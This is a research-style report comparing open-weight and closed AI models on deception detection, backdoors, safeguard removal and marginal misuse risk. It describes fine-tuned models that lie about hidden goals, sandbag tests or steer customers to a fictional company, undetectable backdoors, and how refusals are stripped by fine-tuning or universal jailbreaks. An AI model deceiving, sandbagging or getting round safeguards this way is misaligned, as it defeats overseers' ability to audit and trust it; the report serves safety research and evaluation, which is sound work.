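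In one set of tests, AI agents worked on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another that the user hadn't asked for. The best probe had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. These gaps are small, but they grow when false alarms have to be rare. At a 1% false alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes also cost much less to run.

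The comparison has limits. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the text monitors the agents' actions but not their reasoning, because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable. Monitors based on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best open-weight ones because the companies' APIs blocked many of the requests. This is a practical problem for anyone who uses closed models to monitor other models, and Hugging Face met similar refusals when it investigated its break-in.

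### Lies that a transcript cannot reveal

For the question of access, the most important test in *Telling FIBS* used two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B with different hidden goals. When asked about the same goal, both denied having it, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading only the text could do no better than guess. A probe told the two apart with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

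Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated this with eight fine-tuned models, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them and a little over 0.8 for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender. It was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose. The researchers suspect that this model didn't believe it had this goal when they asked, since the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of it underperforming.

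This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can reveal lies that its outputs don't. But Hollinsworth and colleagues, like Cooney and colleagues before them, used only cases where the model's reasoning made it clear whether it was lying, and unclear cases are probably harder to judge.

Reading token probabilities also worked about as well as reading activations. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", regardless of which word it would have produced. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The developer of a closed model could report these probabilities through an API without releasing the weights. However, the probes were better at detecting hidden side tasks with a low false alarm rate.

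Hollinsworth and colleagues tried the same method on political censorship, using 90 sensitive questions on which Chinese models are known to make false statements. For every model except the smallest, all the probes distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. An uncensored model could catch many of these falsehoods by reading the text (the researchers used one to label the answers). Probes are more useful if the only available monitors are censored on the same topics.

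Having the weights doesn't help if the auditor tests the model in the wrong setting. One of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company when they asked about renting processors, but behaved normally with free users. It denied this to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, which is no more than the probe's false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that talks to free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, whether the model is lying to free users depends on whether "the model" means the weights or the persona.

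### Auditing games

A real auditor doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything, or what. Researchers simulate this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret and another tries to discover it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Cooney and colleagues, the company trained the model to exploit biases in the systems that grade an AI's answers during training, and to refuse to confess. A closed developer can therefore study deception in its own model without publishing the weights.

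*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gave auditors a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to make a developer underestimate how dangerous a model is. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits designed to attract suspicion. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models.

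In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the investigation to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. A small Claude model investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

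| Study | What the auditor could use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase 1 | Transcripts, prompts, probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase 2 | The same, plus fine-tuning | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | Success in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | Success in 58.0% of runs |
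| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | Success in 22.3% of runs |

In the sandbagging game, the auditors wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging in the first phase and missed one model that was. Taylor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the auditors trusting transcripts and prompts too much. The probes correctly detected sandbagging in one model and were more useful than the black-box methods, but they also raised false alarms on the harmless models, and the auditors didn't know how much to trust them.

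The auditors restored every sandbagging model to its full performance on a test by fine-tuning it on a single correct answer from that test. Fine-tuning sometimes improved harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is may care more about its full performance than about whether it was sandbagging. The developer of a closed model could let auditors fine-tune it through an API.

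In AuditBench, the three best tools were all black-box and used another AI model to generate a large variety of prompts. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With other models, they often made no difference or made results worse.

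This is a serious objection to the claim that weights make deception detectable, at least with current tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up relevant evidence that the investigator didn't use, because it ignored the tool, missed the evidence among irrelevant output, or didn't connect it to the right explanation. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

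Open weights can also help auditors who never look at the activations. The most successful tool in AuditBench removed the usual chat format and had the model continue raw text. Another supplied the first words of the model's answer. Both tools need only the model's outputs. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use them freely, but the developer of a closed model decides whether its API allows them.

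### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning has so far been one of the best sources of evidence about deception. Someone who runs an open-weight model sees all of it, but auditors can also read it without the weights if the developer of a closed model chooses to show it to them.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that the most sophisticated known cases of deception by language models relied on written reasoning, but expect that future models may not need it to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers have several times accidentally rewarded or penalised what models wrote in their reasoning during training, which could teach models to write what the developer wants to see.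 Their results suggest that probes could still work if the reasoning became uninformative.

### Why researchers lack clear examples of lying

To measure how good a lie detector is, researchers need answers that they know to be lies. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that they don't have enough of them, because a false statement can have other explanations:

- It may be a reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and it may do so without any aim of making Alice believe something false.
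- It may be fiction. One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by writing a scene, complete with a description of the agent's posture and steady voice.
- The model may believe it. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was very hard to talk it out of this, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

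A detector that performs well on examples like these may be detecting fiction or obedience rather than deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever the model's purpose. As a result, their probes aren't designed to catch a model that misleads people with true statements.

Labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked one scenario from *Liars' Bench*, in which a model supposedly lies to avoid helping someone do harm. Their automated check disagreed with the labels on 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Asking models about themselves is an unreliable alternative. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B said it had a hidden objective, though nobody had trained it to have one.

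Tests of lie detectors are also unavoidably circular. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to establish what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. So the tests contain only lies that some method can detect, and nobody knows how detectors would perform on the rest.

Open weights have helped with this problem more than with any other. Outsiders can give a model a known secret only if they can fine-tune it, and they can share the fine-tuned model only if its weights are public. Cooney and colleagues published their 13 models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues then used the same kinds of models to show that better probes could detect many of the lies. If the models had been closed, other researchers would have needed the developer's permission to check or improve on the work.

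### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Inspection also has a mathematical limit. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and can trigger with a secret input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about models that learn from labelled examples. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

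A trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can find by sending the model inputs and studying its outputs. With certain training methods, the trainer can also plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and all of the training data. The trainer does this by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

The two results somewhat favour white-box access, since the proof against black-box testing is general, while the proof against inspecting the weights covers only particular training methods that are much simpler than those used for a modern language model. Some backdoors in Kimi K3 might therefore be detectable, but having many people inspect its weights would not guarantee finding one.

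A backdoor isn't necessarily deception in the sense used here, because a model can have one without representing anything it says as false. Until someone enters the secret input, there may be no lie for a probe to find. The proofs are about finding a backdoor before someone triggers it, and they don't rule out noticing harmful behaviour afterwards.

### From open models to closed ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, and it isn't clear how well it carries over to the leading closed ones. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that detection generally improved as models became larger or more capable. If that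 continues, probes should work well on the strongest closed models.

One of the few results from a closed model, however, is negative. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Cooney and colleagues. This result covers one older model and an early type of probe, so it doesn't show that closed models are harder to read. Keeping weights on a private server doesn't change the activations, but closed developers may train their models differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their training data, so Anthropic or OpenAI could build similar probes for their own models, though outsiders would need some form of white-box access to verify the results.

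Results don't automatically carry over between open models either. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate detector for each fine-tuned version instead of reusing the original model's detector. Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model can't assume that a probe built for the original still works, and few people who fine-tune one are likely to have checked.

A detector also has to be running when the model lies. A closed-weight developer can run a probe on every conversation it serves, even without telling customers. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use a probe, and a scammer who wants the model to lie to his victims has no reason to use one.

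## Whether safeguards survive once anyone can modify the model

Account checks, filters and lie detectors sit outside the weights, so they do nothing when the person running the model leaves them out. Some developers publish filters for downloaders to use. Mistral has released a small open-weight one called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This may help a school that wants a safe chatbot, but someone who wants help with a crime won't install it.

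That leaves the safeguards in the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to keep it from learning the answers.

### Why refusal is easy to remove

A model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, and developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests in a later stage. The later training makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal, but does little to the knowledge it would have used to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

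Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals only has to change how it responds. If the model had never learned virology, they would have to teach it virology, which takes suitable data and much more training. Refusal is so shallow that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens it by accident.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested how easy it had become to remove models' safeguards. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the FT's report as carried by the Irish Times, says the FT used a free tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced stories describing child sexual abuse and code for stealing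 credit card details.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this kind of removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and Meta declined to comment.

The test shows that the altered models would answer, not that their answers were correct or would help anyone carry out an attack. Still, it is strong evidence that refusal training offers almost no protection against a person with the weights. The problem also extends beyond two companies. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research non-profit FAR.AI tried a range of attacks on 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses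 found in leading open AI models*.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. One approach, called unlearning, takes a finished model and trains it further so that it does badly on a chosen subject and keeps its other abilities. A related method, circuit breaking, works on the model's activations. The developer feeds the model harmful text and trains it until the new activations $h'$ are at right angles to the original ones $h$, so that

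$$h' \cdot h \approx 0$$

The aim is to scramble how the model processes that text. The developer also trains the model to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged.

Some methods go further and simulate an attack during training. In latent adversarial training, the developer alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a similar method, TAR, as a way to give open-weight models tamper-resistant safeguards.

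O'Brien and colleagues report that two other groups later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They add that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

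Like refusal training, these methods probably fail because they start after the model has learned the material. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a developer can only hope to make tampering too expensive or difficult for most attackers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never read the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the training text like this:

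1. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology.
2. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This caught 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.
3. In the strict version, they deleted everything they had flagged. In a milder version, they had a small classifier review the flagged documents from the final stage, which reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%.
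4. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens and compared the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered text.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. To test the models safely, the researchers asked them about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models scored at about chance level on the version of the test that was hardest to answer by guesswork. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

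They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same kind of biology text that they had filtered out. The filtered models held up for as many as 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. The two defences also had different weaknesses:

| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
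| Fine-tunes the model on the missing biology | Mostly holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tunes the model on ordinary Wikipedia text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Fine-tunes the model and puts the passage in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The third row shows the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood the attack in the last row.

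O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker's model can find a dangerous paper with a search tool, the attacker could have found it without the model, so the model may not add much. That is a fair reply for papers that are easy to follow, but it is weaker for papers a novice can't understand, because a capable model could explain them.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The researchers admit that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000 or more, and they think good data is more likely to be the obstacle. The dataset they used covered fairly harmless material, yet it and related datasets and tests had cost their makers over $200,000. A collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

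The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by rewriting the papers to contain errors and mixing the altered versions into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned to recognise likely answers even from false biology.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that filtering could leave models "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests. There is some evidence for this, as other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. If so, a filtered model might agree to help build a weapon but not know how. That would be a good outcome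 for an open-weight model, since its owner could remove the refusals anyway.

These results come from small models with no chatbot training. They are evidence that filtering can work, but weaker evidence that it would work on a model as capable as Kimi K3.

### Training knowledge into removable modules

Filtering makes a model less useful to honest users, because a model that can't help a terrorist with viruses can't help a vaccine researcher much either. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but training several frontier models would be extremely expensive. The research that Amodei called promising in his Anthropic statement is meant to get the same effect from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary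 modules, or GRAM.

GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. If $h$ is the layer's input, its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h)$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the main part of the layer, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on, and the update always changes it. The update changes the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the virology should end up in the module. On ordinary text, the update changes the core, and a random module is sometimes on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Afterwards the developer can delete the virology module and keep the rest.

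Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on virology means that a model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model trained without any virology scores well above zero, because much of the skill in predicting a scientific paper is general knowledge of language.

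By this measure, GRAM came close to matching separately filtered models, and it needed only a fifth as much training to cover five combinations of subjects. Deleting a module withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method tested for comparison.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Filtering let the unlabelled virology through, and the resulting models scored 0.85 on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The researchers think that once a module specialises in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This could matter a great deal, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

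For open-weight models, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the file, because anyone could switch a disabled module back on. The developer could then publish the core and offer the complete model to vetted customers from its own servers, while paying for only one training run.

But this evidence is preliminary. The largest model had 5 billion weights, and the researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They also didn't test putting the missing facts in the prompt. GRAM would presumably have the same weakness there as filtering.

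### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't count on its safeguards lasting can still find out what the model would do without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

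They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained two versions:

- For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find.
- For hacking, they gave it a command line and trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

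On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. With the extra training, it beat OpenAI's rough figure for human experts, but it fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version improved very little, and in simulated computer networks it failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints.

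OpenAI compared these versions with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on almost every internal test, though the two performed similarly on average in a set of biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The biology version was generally stronger than the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but often only by a little.

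Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability people could already download, without substantially advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach the High level.

This was a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests. Its main comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models and so probably underestimated their abilities. But the researchers say they may not have found the model's full abilities. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

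Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its own release under its own framework, without external oversight. They also object that it compared gpt-oss with other available models, a baseline that shifts as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this last point. They warn that a series of releases could each add very little risk but together reach a dangerous level, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

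The complaint about oversight is correct about who made the decision, but outsiders had some part in the process. SecureBio helped with the biology tests, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback. Publishing the weights also lets other groups try similar fine-tuning and check OpenAI's conclusion, but by then it is too late to stop the release. OpenAI did at least publish something to check, whereas Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

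### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

To filter out a dangerous ability, a developer needs to find documents that contain most of what the ability requires and little that other users need. Biology comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because a small share of scientific papers contains much of the specialised knowledge. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues had to delete many harmless documents to remove that knowledge.

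A weaker filter may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered the training data for hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving a dataset is very different from deleting every flagged document, because a fact that appears in many papers will probably survive the loss of half of them.

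Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills. Finding a security flaw to fix it involves much the same work as finding one to exploit it, and both draw on general knowledge of code and networks. A developer could delete articles about famous attacks from the training data, but a model that had read no code would be useless to most paying customers. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely connected to useful ones.

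The gpt-oss test suggests another reason to doubt it. Most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long commands would take, making mistakes with its tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. An agent that improved at long tasks in general could therefore become better at hacking without being trained on any more material about it.

Roland and colleagues gave cybersecurity its own module, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, not whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

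### Closed models can be repaired

People also get past the safeguards of closed models, mostly by finding prompts the safeguards don't stop. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading closed models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from them with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a trick that works on many different requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to break, and The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in those two.

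Keeping the weights closed therefore makes strong safeguards possible, but a developer still has to build them. An attacker who can choose among closed models will presumably pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so making Claude hard to break does little to stop someone who can use Gemini instead.

The main advantage of closed models is that the developer can fix them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an account of FAR.AI's work, says that OpenAI and Google improved the safety of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after FAR.AI told them about weaknesses.

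Developers can't patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so even a flaw that can be exploited without modifying the model is permanent in those copies. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* describes a fixed piece of text that people could reuse across many requests to get past the safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Someone with little skill could keep using it indefinitely.

A closed developer can give up some of this advantage by letting customers fine-tune its models. According to *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, FAR.AI found in February 2025 that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were "illusory and easily removed" through fine-tuning, as were those of the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The weakness came from letting outsiders change the model, whether or not they could download it. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still held the altered versions and could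 delete them, while DeepSeek couldn't delete other people's copies of R1.

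## How much risk a released model adds

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by arguing that even a deliberately dangerous version would add only slightly to the help with biology that people could already download. This is a claim about marginal risk. If $R$ is the expected harm from some kind of misuse, then

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with the release}} - R_{\text{without it}}$$

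A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if criminals already have something just as good. The risk without the release is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe it once a developer has published the weights.

### Estimating marginal risk step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. They tried it on two kinds of misuse. One was altering photographs to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the analysis went roughly like this:

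1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target public figures and people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Websites can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates this between them.
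4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues found plenty. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and the result is much easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop. Several real cases had already harmed people.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of these models can run on a phone, so keeping them out of people's hands isn't feasible. Cracking down on versions built for this purpose is.
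6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, even if developers find robust safeguards for future models, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in this case.

Kapoor and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about automated searches for security flaws. Hackers had used automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders could use the new models to find and fix the same flaws. They also knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to find flaws for malicious purposes. But they were writing in February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between them. Both assumptions need checking again in 2026.

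Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of hacking. They point out that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't by itself show that open models have increased the risk. Their own framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

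### When the baseline moves

Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the last. A regulator blocks any model that is more than 10% better than what attackers already have. All ten models pass, but the gains multiply:

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

Attackers end up with a tool 63% more useful than the one they started with, although every step looked small. Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem after testing gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues raised it as an objection to OpenAI's decision.

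One reply is to use the same baseline for every release. Kapoor and colleagues say that analysts can measure marginal risk against a baseline other than the status quo, including a hypothetical one. If the regulator compared every model with the original one, it would block the second release, because two 5% increases compound to just over 10% ($1.05^2 = 1.1025$).

However, a fixed baseline can overstate how much a single release adds. By the time the tenth developer applies, attackers already have a model that is 55% more useful than the original, so blocking the tenth release would prevent only the last 8 points of the 63-point increase. A moving baseline suits a developer that wants to know what its own release would change, but a government that can set one rule for all ten developers should consider the total increase.

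Another reply is that defences may improve between releases. The 63% figure covers only what attackers gain, and much of that gain could disappear if software companies use each new model to fix their products. How much disappears depends on how quickly defenders in a particular field can act.

Even for a single release, the choice of baseline can decide how much risk the model appears to add. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how much of a working attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and its successor GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to Z.ai's own figures, relayed in My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2, having given the same base model more training. On this test, GLM-5.3 adds 30 percentage points if the baseline is GLM-5.2, but nothing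 if the baseline is the closed Claude Mythos Preview, which had already scored 57.2% according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The second comparison makes sense only for an attacker who can use Mythos Preview freely. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that comparing an open release with a closed one requires examining how well the closed model's safeguards work.

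### How far behind open models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI measured a lag of three months and about 7 points.

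*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested models' hacking ability in two ways. The first was a set of 70 tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that would need an expert with ten years' experience. The second was a group of simulated computer networks that a model had to break into without help. One required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

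| Who measured it | What they measured | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leaders | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
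| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from early and mid 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up in hacking. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, makes this less certain, although Epoch and AISI used different tests.

These lags measure how long open models took to match an older closed model, not how far they are behind the best model available now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference using another general index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. If closed models suddenly improve a lot, the measured lag can stay at four months while the difference in ability becomes much larger.

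The true gap may also be larger because developers can tune their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who ran private tests often used outside hosts for the open models, and a host may have served a degraded version, which would make the open models look worse than they are.

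AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon match the big improvement in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

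### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in risk

A model four months behind the frontier can still add a lot of risk, because an attacker can use a better model's abilities only as far as its safeguards allow.

In August 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI published an evaluation of GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of them. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," said SaferAI's Henry Papadatos. GLM-5.2 may be the most capable model available to a criminal who can't get past the safeguards on Opus, even though Opus is stronger.

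CAISI's findings on refusals were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating such a purpose. The two evaluations therefore agree on hacking tasks that could serve a legitimate purpose. In any case, anyone who runs GLM-5.2's weights can remove its refusals.

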